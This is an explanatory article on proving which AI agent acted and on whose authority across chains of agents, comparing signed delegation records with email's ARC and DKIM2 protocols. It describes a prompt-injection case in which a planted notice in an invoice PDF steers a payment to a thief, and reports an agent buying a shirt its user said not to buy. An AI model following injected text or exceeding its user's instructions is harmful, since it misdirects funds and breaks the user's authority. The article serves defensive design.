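# Proving which AI agent acted, and on whose authority, through chains of agents and tools

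## What must be proved when an agent acts through others

An AI agent is a program, driven by a language model, that chooses and takes actions for a person or organization, called its principal. Many agents pass work along. An orchestrator splits a task among other agents, which call tools, meaning programs or services that read data or act. A hop is the passage of a request or result from one party to the next. At the last hop, the service that moves the money or deletes the file may be acting on an instruction that several language models have reworded, sent by a program the service's operator has never heard of.

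The service, or an investigator afterwards, then has to establish the action's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled the request on the way. Six banks want AI shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Four of the largest US banks let outside agents look at customers' accounts but not move money on their own, as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October. Agents have had little proof of provenance to offer banks. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), which proposes a token that records who delegated what to whom, cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests cryptographically.

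### Alice's invoice

Suppose Alice tells her orchestrator to pay a supplier's invoice of 480 euros, and sets a limit of 500. The orchestrator gives the invoice, a PDF, to a reader agent, which returns a two-line summary with the amount and the supplier's account number. The orchestrator then instructs a payment agent, which calls the bank's transfer tool. The bank receives an order to send 480 euros to an account. Alice didn't write that order or type the account number, which came from the PDF through the reader's summary.

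Nobody has misbehaved so far. The reader and the orchestrator change the content they pass on because that is the job Alice gave them, which makes both of them rewriting intermediaries.

If Alice later disputes the payment, the bank might want proof of four separate claims:

- the caller: which agent called the transfer tool;
- the authority: who authorized the call, and within what scope, meaning what limits;
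- the content: what each party received and what it passed on;
- the match: whether the payment was what Alice wanted.

US banking associations have asked the US standards agency NIST for guides on roughly the first three: which automated system is acting, what it may do and what records exist if something goes wrong. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* quotes their comments. A customer with a complaint usually starts from the match.

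*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, specifies the caller and the authority in more detail. For each action it records a call chain P = [p₀, p₁, …, pₖ], where p₀ is the originating principal and each later p is the agent at that depth. It also records which agent planned the action, which one executed it, which tool it called and which constraints the system checked. Authority is the intersection of what every party along P could permit at that moment. If Alice allows 500 euros, the orchestrator's own ceiling is 2,000, and the payment agent may pay only listed suppliers, the payment agent can send at most 500 euros, and only to a listed supplier.

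For Alice's invoice, P runs from Alice to the orchestrator to the payment agent. The reader is not on P, and it neither has nor should have the power to pay. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* works through a similar case with a payer, a bookkeeper agent and a banking agent, in which only the banking agent needs banking authority. But the reader's summary determined which account received the 480 euros, so even a flawless record of delegation would leave out the party with the most influence over where the money went.

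*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats recording provenance and reconstructing the chain of principals as the same operation, since both follow "acted on behalf of" links back to a human. That seems right for authority, but an investigator also needs to trace the reader's influence, which follows links from a piece of text to the step that used it.

### Digests and signatures

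A digest is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a word or a film, into 256 bits, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. Anyone who holds the digest of Alice's invoice can check a copy of the PDF against it without trusting whoever kept the copy. But a digest doesn't show who computed it, so someone who alters a message can also compute a new digest to match.

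Public-key signatures identify the author of a message. Alice generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key sk secret and publishes the public key pk. To sign a message m, she computes s = Sign(sk, m). A verifier, the party that checks before relying on the message, runs Verify(pk, m, s), which succeeds only if someone holding sk produced s from exactly those bytes. The check needs only the public key, so an outsider can verify Alice's signature without being able to forge one. This matters in disputes like the one *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes, in which one organization's agent hands a task to another's, harm follows, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone authorized it. A neutral third party has to check the record without trusting either side's logs.

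The mathematics in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) depends on trusting four things: the software that observes and signs an agent's output, the secrecy of the private key, the registry that matches public keys to their owners, and the verifier's own code. Liu and Yu allow everything else to be hostile, including the language models, the tools' replies and the network.

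### Changing one field

Alice's instruction to her orchestrator might look like this:

```json
{
  "from": "alice",
  "to": "orchestrator",
  "task": "pay invoice 2217",
  "limit_eur": 500,
  "expires": "2026-12-12T18:00:00Z",
  "nonce": "7f3a91"
}
```

The nonce is a value that Alice uses only once. She signs these bytes and sends the signature with them. If somebody changes 500 to 5000 and forwards the message with her original signature, the verifier's check on the new bytes fails.

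The signature check would also fail if a program had harmlessly swapped two fields or removed a space, because the signature covers the message's exact bytes, not its meaning. Designers therefore specify one exact format for a message before anyone signs it. Dalugoda uses a published standard, canonical JSON, while Liu and Yu sort the fields into a set order. Even so, when a check fails, the verifier cannot tell whether someone raised the limit tenfold or only changed the spacing, or which party did it.

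An orchestrator that has to change the message can easily avoid the failure in two ways, but both lose the record of what Alice signed. It can delete her signature, which leaves the next party with an unsigned message and no evidence that a signed one existed. Or it can sign the new version with its own key. That signature verifies, but it proves only that the orchestrator vouches for a limit of 5,000, and the message no longer shows Alice's limit of 500. To preserve her limit, the orchestrator would have to pass on her signed message unchanged alongside its own, and include a digest of hers in the part that it signs.

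### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Web services mostly decide whom to serve by checking a token, a piece of data that a caller presents to show identity or permission. An authorization server issues the token, typically after the user has logged in and agreed. The most common kind is the bearer token, which *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any party in possession of it can use. If the orchestrator gives the payment agent a bearer token for Alice's account, and a copy ends up in the reader's logs, the bank cannot tell whether a call came from the payment agent or from someone who read the logs.

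Binding a token to a key prevents a thief from using the token without the key. Under *RFC 9449*, a 2023 standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, the authorization server ties the token to the caller's public key. The caller then sends a small signed proof with each request to show that it holds the matching private key. A key-bound token is therefore good evidence about the caller, but it is no evidence of the amount or account number, because the proof covers the request's address and method and leaves out the body, where those details are.

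### What a signature can establish

The caller's identity is the easiest of the four claims to prove. A signature or a key-bound token identifies a key, and a registry connects the key to an agent. The bank can identify the caller only as precisely as the registry does. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that a retailer may be able to identify the company that provides an agent but not the particular agent.

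A signature can also establish authority, provided that Alice signed the limits of this task. The bank then only has to compare 480 with 500. In practice, the authority was often granted before the task and covers more than the task requires. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The user approved the agent's access weeks earlier, so the retailer sees a valid token and ships the shirt. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's systems. Each company's records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

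Holding a user's credential is weaker evidence of the user's authorization when an agent works for someone over a long period and chooses its own next steps. *Artificial Id* (2026), which deals with such agents, concludes that holding the credential is not enough to show that the user authorized a particular action. It calls for a record of which agent started the action, which delegation covered it, which tool or credential the agent used, and what changed in the world as a result.

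Luitel proposes turning the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce (search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the authority to buy) and having the user approve those limits before the agent starts. US law does not yet require as much. A Senate bill of July 2026, S. 5051, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation. According to Fortune's article, however, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

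If the reader's operator signs a digest of the summary, nobody can later swap in another summary unnoticed, but the signature doesn't show whether the summary is faithful to the PDF. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, because a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. They found little reporting of records protected against tampering, so even the protection a signature gives is rare.

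No signature establishes the match. The clearest reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or a document, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Suppose a thief inserts a false notice into the PDF that the supplier's bank details have changed. The reader agent puts the new account number in its summary, the orchestrator passes it on, and the payment agent sends the thief 480 euros. Every signature verifies and the amount is within the limit, so the bank can't tell a hijacked agent with valid credentials from an obedient one. The evidence would be the same if the reader agent had misread a digit.

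Alice can include more of her wishes in what she signs. If she had signed the supplier's account number along with the limit, the bank could have refused the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses this approach for payments made while the user is absent, which Google added in version 0.2. The agent first repeats back its understanding of the purchase, and the user authenticates and signs a "mandate" listing the conditions. Google also developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, with Mastercard. According to Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, it likewise ties the user to a key and records constraints, scope and rules for further delegation.

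Signed conditions can't capture everything a user wants. One of AP2's examples is an order for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A payment service can check the price, but "close to the main stage" takes judgment, and a mandate doesn't include wishes the user never stated. Who bears a loss can depend on whether the agent followed its instructions. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Such a rule is workable only if someone can show what the instructions were.

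### Six ways a chain can fail

A scheme that claims to prove what happened along a chain of agents should face six tests.

| Failure | In Alice's payment | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Someone raises the limit from 500 to 5,000 on the way | Alice's signature over the original message |
| Removal of a hop | The record runs straight from Alice to the payment agent, without the orchestrator | A digest of the previous record inside each signed record |
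| Invention of a hop | A stranger's agent presents a record in which the orchestrator hired it | The absence of the orchestrator's own signature on that hop |
| Replay | Someone sends the same valid payment order twice | A nonce and an expiry time, plus a bank that remembers the nonces it has seen |
| Honest rewriting | The reader turns a three-page invoice into two lines | Signed digests of the text before and after, which prove a change and leave its accuracy open |
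| A lying participant | The reader signs a summary with a false account number | A comparison with the invoice itself |

If Alice, the orchestrator and the payment agent each sign a separate record, anyone can delete the orchestrator's record and the other two will still verify. Liu and Yu find that separate signatures miss this kind of removal, and that the smallest fix is for each record to include a signed reference to the one before. If the payment agent's record contains a digest of the orchestrator's, deleting the orchestrator's record leaves a digest that matches no remaining record. The same references also catch a genuine record transplanted from elsewhere, such as Alice's approval of last month's invoice.

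Signatures don't stop replay, because a copied order carries the same valid signature as the original. Replay can also get around Alice's 500-euro limit if the limit is applied to each order separately, since two orders of 480 euros each stay under it but total 960. A nonce prevents replay only if someone keeps a list of the nonces already used. In Liu and Yu's prototype, each verifier keeps its own list, so a record that one bank has already accepted could still pass at another.

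A signature check can't distinguish honest rewriting from tampering, because both change the bytes and invalidate the old signature. Rejecting every change would stop Alice's orchestrator from working, but accepting any change with a fresh signature would let the thief's account number through.

An agent that records a false account is the hardest to deal with. Dalugoda concedes that if an injected instruction leads a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading description, the protocol alone cannot detect it. The signature still ties the false summary to a key, so an investigator who finds the original PDF can see whose account of it was wrong. Collusion weakens this evidence, because in all three chained designs that Liu and Yu compare, an attacker who controls the keys at both ends of a hop can forge the hop between them.

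## ARC: signed forwarding records for email

Intermediaries that rewrite messages for honest reasons caused problems for email long before they did for AI agents. A mailing list, for example, receives one person's message, changes it slightly and sends it to every subscriber. The changes are harmless, but they make genuine messages look forged to receiving servers.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy in which each intermediary signs a statement of the message's authentication results on arrival. The IETF published ARC as an experiment, and its members have argued for much of 2026 about whether to retire it.

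### Why mailing lists make genuine messages fail

Suppose Alice writes from alice@shop.example to a mailing list for shopkeepers. The list's server puts "[Shops]" in front of her subject line and adds a footer with instructions for unsubscribing. A server that receives the list's copy applies three checks.

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, checks the sending server. The owner of shop.example publishes the network addresses of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver compares them with the address of the connecting server. Here that server belongs to the mailing list and its address is not among those published, so SPF fails.

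DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a message's content. Alice's mail server signs a digest of the body and chosen header fields, such as the sender and the subject. The server publishes its public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. The tag changes the subject and the footer changes the body, so Alice's signature no longer verifies.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties these results to the address shown in the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain in that address. The owner of shop.example can also ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail. Some forwarders substitute their own return address, which lets SPF pass for the forwarder's domain, but DMARC still fails because the From line has a different domain. A receiver that honors the owner's request to reject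 failures will therefore reject a message that Alice really wrote.

The owner of shop.example can't solve this by listing every forwarder in its SPF record. Adams and Levine (2026) explain in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that the forwarders are outside the message author's control and too numerous to list.

### What each intermediary signs

An intermediary that takes part in ARC adds three header fields to the message:

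- **ARC-Authentication-Results** holds the results of the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks that the intermediary made when the message arrived.
- **ARC-Message-Signature** is a signature over the message as it leaves, including the body and any changes the intermediary made.
- **ARC-Seal** is a signature over the ARC fields, both the new ones and those that earlier intermediaries added. It doesn't cover the body.

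Write Aₙ for the results that the nth intermediary records, Mₙ for its message signature and Sₙ for its seal. Leaving out some formatting details, the two signatures are:

Mₙ = Sign(skₙ, headersₙ, digest(bodyₙ))

Sₙ = Sign(skₙ, A₁, M₁, S₁, …, Aₙ, Mₙ, cvₙ)

If the next intermediary adds a footer, Mₙ no longer verifies, but Sₙ still does because it doesn't cover the body. The chain of seals can therefore remain valid even if the text changes at every hop.

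All three fields carry the same instance number, i, which starts at 1 and rises by one with each intermediary, up to 50. The seal also carries a chain validation value, cv, in which the intermediary records the result of checking the chain it received. The value is "none" if the message arrived without ARC fields, "pass" if the existing chain verified and "fail" if it didn't.

An intermediary must first make all its changes to the message, then work out its instance number, and then add the results, the message signature and the seal.

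### A message with two intermediaries

Bob subscribes to the shopkeepers' list through his old university address at alumni.example, which forwards everything to his mailbox at mail.example. The alumni service adds a line at the bottom asking for donations. Alice's message reaches mail.example with these fields, shortened here, with the newest at the top:

```text
ARC-Seal: i=2; cv=pass; d=alumni.example; b=...
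ARC-Message-Signature: i=2; d=alumni.example;
    h=from:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=2; alumni.example;
    spf=fail; dkim=fail; dmarc=fail; arc=pass
ARC-Seal: i=1; cv=none; d=lists.example; b=...
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=lists.example;
    h=from:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; lists.example;
    spf=pass; dkim=pass; dmarc=pass
DKIM-Signature: d=shop.example;
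    h=from:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
From: alice@shop.example
Subject: [Shops] Late deliveries
```

Here d is the domain whose key made the signature, h lists the signed header fields, bh is the digest of the body and b is the signature.

To validate the chain, mail.example works through the following steps:

1. It collects the ARC fields. If there are none, the result is "none". If there are more than 50 sets, the result is "fail".
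2. It reads the newest seal. If that seal has cv=fail, the chain fails.
3. It checks the structure. Each set must have exactly one of each field, the instance numbers must run from 1 without gaps or repeats, and cv must be "none" in the first set and "pass" in all the others.
4. It verifies the newest message signature. If this fails, someone has changed the message since the last intermediary signed it, and the chain fails.
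5. It may also work backward through the older message signatures to find the oldest one that still verifies. A failure at this step doesn't break the chain.
6. It verifies every seal, from the newest to the oldest. A single failure breaks the chain.
7. If nothing has failed, the result is "pass".

Bob's copy of the message gives these results:

| Signature | Result at mail.example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
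| Alice's DKIM signature | Fails | The list changed the subject and body |
| Message signature of lists.example | Fails | The alumni service added a line |
| Message signature of alumni.example | Verifies | Nobody has changed the message since |
| Seal of lists.example | Verifies | The ARC fields are intact |
| Seal of alumni.example | Verifies | The ARC fields are intact |

The chain passes even though two of the five signatures don't verify, and the failures help show where the message was changed. Alice's DKIM signature verified when the message reached lists.example but not when it reached alumni.example, so the list changed something. The list's message signature must have verified at alumni.example, because otherwise the alumni service could not have recorded arc=pass. That signature fails now, so the alumni service changed something too. These conclusions depend on both services having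 reported their checks truthfully.

The message fails DMARC at mail.example, but Andersen and colleagues let mail.example decide whether to accept the list's record that the message passed earlier. If mail.example delivers the failing message because of ARC, it can say so in its regular DMARC report to the owner of shop.example and list the domains that sealed the message.

The seals expose crude tampering with the chain. If someone deletes the list's set, the numbering starts at 2, and renumbering the alumni service's set breaks its signatures. However, an intermediary that doesn't take part in ARC leaves no gap, so a valid chain doesn't necessarily list everyone who handled the message. ARC is also brittle, because a failed DNS lookup during validation counts as a permanent failure and nobody can restart a broken chain. A receiver must then treat the message as if it had no chain.

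### A valid chain around a forged message

Andersen and colleagues compare an ARC record to testimony by an identifiable witness. Once the list has changed Alice's message, nobody else can repeat the check the list made when it arrived. Under their rules, the chain's validity does not depend on whether the recorded results are accurate.

A thief who controls relay.example can exploit this easily. They write a message from "alice@shop.example" announcing new bank details, add a record that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed, and sign it with relay.example's key. The chain has one set, its structure is correct and both signatures verify. A receiver that trusts a message because its ARC chain passes will deliver this one as Alice's.

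Ignoring chains from unknown domains stops this version, but there is a subtler one. Gondwana (2017), in *ARC-Seal is meaningless security theatre*, showed how a dishonest intermediary can reuse a genuine chain. Gondwana, then chief executive of the email company FastMail, raised the problem on the mailing list of the IETF's DMARC working group two years before ARC's publication. Applied to Alice's message, the attack goes like this:

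1. The thief subscribes to the shopkeepers' list and receives a genuine message from Alice, with the list's set attached.
2. The thief throws away Alice's text, writes the false bank details in its place and keeps the list's set.
3. The thief adds a second set from relay.example, with arc=pass in the results, a message signature over the new text and a seal with cv=pass.

The receiver finds that the newest message signature and both seals verify. The list's message signature fails, but it would also fail if relay.example had only added a footer. The oldest record in the chain is the list's genuine statement that a message from shop.example passed every check. The trick works as long as lists.example keeps its public key in DNS.

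Gondwana concluded that a receiver has to trust the most recent signer, which makes checking the older seals wasted effort. Trust also doesn't pass along the chain. In Gondwana's example, Gmail trusts a mailing list to check signatures, and the list accepts mail from a forwarder it has no reason to suspect, but Gmail doesn't trust that forwarder. Gondwana proposed dropping the seal and having each intermediary's message signature cover that intermediary's own results. When others in the discussion had doubts, Gondwana offered to forge a chain and post it.

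The receiver can rely on the list without trusting relay.example only when the list's own message signature still verifies, because that shows the signed text is unchanged since the list sent it. Someone could still resend the intact message to thousands of other people, an attack that Andersen and colleagues acknowledge, but could not put new bank details in it. If that signature fails, any intermediary after the list could have written the text.

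Seth Blank, one of ARC's authors, replied in the same discussion that people could argue about the seal forever or settle it quickly by starting the experiment. The published protocol lists the seal's value as an open question.

Allow lists of known intermediaries leave two further weaknesses. Suppose mail.example accepts any valid chain sealed by alumni.example, which forwards whatever arrives for Bob. The thief sends the forged message to Bob's alumni address, and the alumni service correctly records dmarc=fail, then seals and forwards the message. If mail.example checks only whether the chain is valid, it accepts the forgery despite the recorded failure. If the alumni service checks carelessly and records dmarc=pass, reading the record won't reveal the forgery either.

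A compromised intermediary is worse, because an attacker who takes over the alumni service can sign any results with the correct key. Adams and Levine observe that favorable treatment for "trusted" intermediaries gave attackers a reason to infiltrate or imitate them. Andersen and colleagues had written that "ARC is not a trust framework" and warned receivers to be suspicious of every sealer.

### What the experiment found

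Adams and Levine wrote their draft after about ten years of experience with ARC, whose first version dates from 2015. They ask the IETF to reclassify the protocol as Historic, which would discourage people from adopting it.

ARC worked early on within single organizations, where operators used it to check that messages hadn't changed unexpectedly as they passed through several of the company's own servers. The operators controlled every signer, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust any of them.

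A receiver could easily verify the signatures in an ARC chain, but before overruling a DMARC failure it also had to decide whether to trust each signer. When the signers were strangers, that required a reputation system covering potentially thousands of intermediaries, with new ones appearing all the time. Attempts to build such a system for the whole internet failed, and Adams and Levine know of no plan for another. Even the early adopters that validated chains fell back on allow lists of intermediaries they always or mostly trusted. These lists worked for particular partners but didn't help a small club's mailing list that no large provider had heard of.

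Receivers also had to set their own rules for how many hops to honor, what to do with a partly broken chain, and which record to believe when two disagreed. Their rules differed, so an intermediary that sealed its mail correctly couldn't predict how receivers would treat it.

The draft's other main criticism is that ARC identifies who changed a message but not what they changed or why. An unsubscribe footer and a replaced account number produce the same result at the receiver, where an old signature fails and a new one verifies. This makes the lack of a reputation system much more damaging, because mail.example would rely far less on the list's reputation if it could tell that the list had added only a tag and a footer.

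The April version of the draft summarizes what operators and implementers widely reported, and contains no measurements. Andersen and colleagues had said that, to succeed, ARC should get legitimate mail delivered at least as reliably as the rules of thumb receivers already used, but Adams and Levine don't report that comparison. Their account is good evidence that receivers relied on allow lists, but it doesn't show how much legitimate mail ARC saved from rejection.

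### The case for keeping it

The proposal first appeared in December 2025 as *Concluding the ARC Experiment*, and Adams asked the DMARC working group to take it up the next month. The main complaint was the missing measurements. Douglas Foster (2026) objected that nobody had set up a process to collect data on ARC's uses and failures, and that the proposed wording assumed a consensus the group hadn't reached.

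Seth Blank (2026), by then a co-chair of the group but writing as an individual, had seen evidence that Google and Microsoft used ARC heavily and found it valuable. On their support pages, the companies tell senders who modify messages to seal them with ARC. Blank thought it would be a mistake to retire a protocol clearly in use before asking these companies for data, and wanted to leave ARC's retirement to whatever replaced it. Two days later, after hearing from Gondwana and others, Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was ready.

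ARC's defenders also dispute the claim that nobody can keep track of forwarders. Alessandro Vesely (2026) pointed out that somebody has to set up forwarding, usually with the user's verification and consent. If receivers managed each subscription separately, Bob could tell mail.example that he expects mail from the shopkeepers' list, and mail.example would not need to judge how the list behaves toward anyone else. Vesely blamed ARC's limited adoption on a lack of guidance. Jones, Rae-Grant and colleagues (2016) had begun a companion guide, *Recommended Usage of the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC)*, but the draft expired.

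The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. CaptainDNS (2026), an email tools company, lists Gmail, Apple's iCloud and Microsoft 365 as services where ARC still matters in practice, in Microsoft's case through "trusted sealers". Microsoft's trusted sealers are an allow list, which is useful to a large provider that can judge the signers it deals with most. Vesely's proposal is also an allow list, but each user supplies the entries. Neither list gives a receiver reason to believe a signer that it and its users have never dealt with.

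Michael Hammer (2026), in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, saw no reason to hurry. ARC's proposed successor, DKIM2, had no publicly available running code in February. DKIM2 would record changes so that a receiver can undo them, and Clayton (2024), in *What do do with ARC*, had described making ARC unnecessary as one of its aims.

The working group nevertheless took on the proposal. The IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page lists a milestone, added in April, to request ARC's move to Historic status by November 30, 2026. The IETF's archive shows that list members were still discussing ARC in August, in a thread titled "Whose reputation matters in an ARC chain?"

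A revised draft appeared on October 21. On November 14 the group's chair, Barry Leiba, proposed marking the draft "dead" and returning to ARC's status once DKIM2 is finished, with comments open until November 30, the same day as the milestone. This account of the proposal comes from *ARC is being retired* (2026), a page by Suped, which sells DMARC monitoring. ARC was still officially Experimental when Suped updated the page on November 22. Suped advised readers to keep running ARC systems that work, but never to let a valid chain alone override a DMARC failure.

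### The orchestrator's word at Alice's bank

Alice's orchestrator is in much the same position as the mailing list. It receives her signed instruction and writes a new one for the payment agent. Suppose it attaches a signed statement modeled on ARC:

```text
i=1; orchestrator.example; alice-signature=pass; limit-eur=500
```

The bank receives this statement with the order for 480 euros. It can verify that the orchestrator's key signed the statement, but not that Alice signed anything, because the order no longer contains the bytes she signed. A dishonest orchestrator could make the same statement about a request that never existed. Someone could also reuse a genuine statement that doesn't identify its invoice, much as Gondwana's forger reuses an old chain.

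The bank could accept such statements only from orchestrators it has approved. An allow list is more practical for a bank than for an email provider, since a bank can require a contract, an audit and a promise to cover losses before it approves an orchestrator. Customers who use a small company's agents or have built their own would be shut out, as small mailing lists were.

Approving an orchestrator also wouldn't protect the bank from everything that orchestrator might sign. An orchestrator that takes instructions from any agent that contacts it is permissive in the same way as the alumni service, and a thief would look for one. Prompt injection adds a danger that email forwarders hardly face, because a thief can use it to get an honest orchestrator's signature without stealing a key. The bank also can't look for a small change such as an added footer, because the orchestrator normally rewrites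 the whole instruction.

If the orchestrator passes on Alice's short signed instruction unchanged with the new order, the bank can check the limit against her signature instead of relying on an intermediary's record, as an ARC receiver does. The bank would still depend on the orchestrator for the account number, which Alice never signed.

The signed statement is more useful to an investigator than to a bank deciding whether to pay. Adams and Levine want receivers to stop basing delivery decisions on ARC unless they have a sound basis for trusting the signers, but accept that receivers may keep verifying ARC for forensic purposes. If Alice denies having asked for the payment, the investigator can ask the orchestrator's operator to produce the instruction whose signature the statement lists as valid.

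## DKIM2: recording changes so that they can be undone

ARC depends heavily on reputation because its records don't show what an intermediary changed. Under DKIM2, its proposed successor, an intermediary that alters a message attaches instructions for undoing the change. The receiver uses them to rebuild the earlier message and checks it against what the author signed.

Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2024) first proposed the idea in November 2024, in *DKIM2 Why DKIM needs replacing, and what a replacement would look like*, as a way for receivers to see who had inserted bad content. The three engineers, from Fastmail, Yahoo and Google, are now writing the specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, and published version 09 on November 1 (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026). It is a working draft of the IETF's DKIM group, which has not yet submitted it for approval.

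### Two new header fields

A **Message-Instance** field describes one version of the message. Alice's mail server adds the first, numbered m=1, and an intermediary adds another if it changes the message. Each field holds a digest of the header fields and a digest of the body. If there was an earlier version, the field also holds a recipe for rebuilding it.

A **DKIM2-Signature** field records one hop. It holds a sequence number i, the signer's domain d, a timestamp and the number of the newest Message-Instance. It also holds the hop's sender and recipient addresses, mf and rt, which mail servers give each other during delivery. These can differ from the From and To lines that Bob sees.

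Write Vₘ for the mth Message-Instance, Sᵢ for the ith signature and tᵢ for the other contents of that signature's field. If Alice writes to the shopkeepers' list and the list changes her message, the two signatures are:

S₁ = Sign(sk_shop, V₁, t₁)

S₂ = Sign(sk_lists, V₁, V₂, S₁, t₂)

The signatures cover the digests, not the text itself, so S₁ still verifies after the list changes the message. But the changed text no longer matches the digests in V₁, so the recipe has to undo the changes to restore the match.

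### Undoing a tag and a footer

Alice sends this message, shown with only three of its header fields:

```text
From: alice@shop.example
To: shops@lists.example
Subject: Late deliveries

Hello all,
My supplier is a week late again.
Is anyone else waiting?
```

The list tags the subject and adds a two-line footer:

```text
From: alice@shop.example
To: shops@lists.example
Subject: [Shops] Late deliveries

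Hello all,
My supplier is a week late again.
Is anyone else waiting?
--
To unsubscribe, write to leave@lists.example
```

Its recipe for getting back to Alice's version is short:

```json
{
  "h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Late deliveries"]}]},
  "b": [{"c": [1, 3]}]
}
```

The "h" part covers the header fields and the "b" part covers the body. A "d" step supplies data, here the old subject. A "c" step copies a range of lines, here lines 1 to 3, from the message as it arrived. The footer disappears because no step copies lines 4 and 5. The From and To fields stay unchanged because the recipe doesn't include them.

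If the list had also reworded Alice's second line, the body recipe would copy line 1, supply her original second line as data and copy line 3. Copy steps can only move forward through the message, so if an intermediary swaps two paragraphs, its recipe has to include one of them as data.

Suppose that Bob now subscribes directly from his mailbox at mail.example. His copy arrives with these fields, where H and B stand for the header and body digests:

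```text
Message-Instance: m=1; h=sha256:H1:B1
DKIM2-Signature: i=1; m=1; t=...; d=shop.example;
    mf=<alice@shop.example>; rt=<shops@lists.example>; s=...
Message-Instance: m=2; r=(the recipe); h=sha256:H2:B2
DKIM2-Signature: i=2; m=2; t=...; d=lists.example; f=exploded;
    mf=<bounces@lists.example>; rt=<bob@mail.example>; s=...
```

In a real message, the recipe and the addresses are in base64, an encoding that uses only plain letters, digits and a few symbols. To verify the message, mail.example can work through these steps:

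1. It compares the sender and recipient addresses of the delivery with mf and rt in the newest signature.
2. It computes the digests of the message as received and compares them with H2 and B2.
3. It applies the recipe, which gives the old subject and Alice's three lines.
4. It computes the digests of the rebuilt message and compares them with H1 and B1.
5. It fetches both domains' public keys from DNS and verifies S₁ and S₂.
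6. It checks that the domain in the From line matches the first signer, shop.example.
7. It checks that the two hops connect and that neither signature is more than 14 days old.

Before computing a header digest, the server puts the field names in lowercase, tidies the spacing and sorts the fields by name. In step 4 it therefore hashes these lines:

```text
from:alice@shop.example
subject:Late deliveries
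to:shops@lists.example
```

If everything matches, the result is PASS, and mail.example has verified that Alice's server signed exactly those three lines and that subject. With ARC, it would have had to trust the list's report that Alice's signature was valid on arrival. It can also determine what the list changed, because the list must have added whatever the recipe doesn't copy and removed whatever the recipe supplies as data.

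In a longer chain, the server starts from the message as received, undoes one recipe at a time, and checks each rebuilt version against the digests for that version.

### Binding each hop to a sender and a recipient

DKIM2 connects hops into a chain of custody by requiring each signer's mf address to belong to a domain that the previous signer addressed in rt. Alice's server addressed shops@lists.example and the list then sent from bounces@lists.example, so the two hops connect. A subdomain of lists.example would also match.

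Some services receive mail at one domain and send it from another. If the list sent its mail from mailer.example, it could add an extra signature from lists.example that names mailer.example as the next signer. The next signature must then come from exactly that domain.

The chain makes it harder to hide a hop. If a later relay deletes the list's fields and signs in the list's place, the relay's sender address won't match the lists.example address that Alice's server recorded. A forwarder that sends the message to a new address without signing also causes a mismatch, but in ARC it would leave no gap.

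The addresses also help against replay. In the original DKIM, a signature doesn't depend on who receives the message, so a spammer can get a reputable provider to sign one bad message, then resend it to millions of people. With DKIM2, a copy signed for bob@mail.example fails verification if it is sent to carol@mail.example. The spammer can resend it only if they received it at their own domain and add a signature from that domain.

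An intermediary that sends copies to several addresses must also mark them as "exploded", as the list does above. A large provider can count messages with the same original digests and be suspicious of unmarked copies that came through an intermediary. A spammer who marks the copies correctly will still pass verification, so the provider has to decide whether it trusts that domain to send so many copies. The 14-day limit lets providers discard old digests.

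### Changes that nobody can undo

Some intermediaries remove text precisely so that nobody downstream will see it. A company's gateway might delete a credit card number or a malicious attachment, and a full recipe would put it back into the message's header. For these cases DKIM2 has the null body recipe:

```json
{"b": null}
```

By signing this, the gateway declares that the earlier body cannot be recreated. It must still record any header field changes in full. The companion draft *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) recommends that sanitizing systems use null recipes and that receivers not treat one from a known security service as suspicious.

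The receiver can still verify every signature, compare the current body with the gateway's digest and see which domain declared the break, but it can't connect the current body to Alice's. The result is PERMERROR, a permanent error, and the receiver decides under its own policy whether to accept the message. Clayton and colleagues expect null recipes mainly where the gateway has a contract with the next recipient. Without such a contract, nobody further along is supposed to sign and forward the message.

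Alice's digest stays in the record despite the null recipe. An investigator who gets her original from her sent folder can check that copy against B1, even though mail.example could not rebuild the original.

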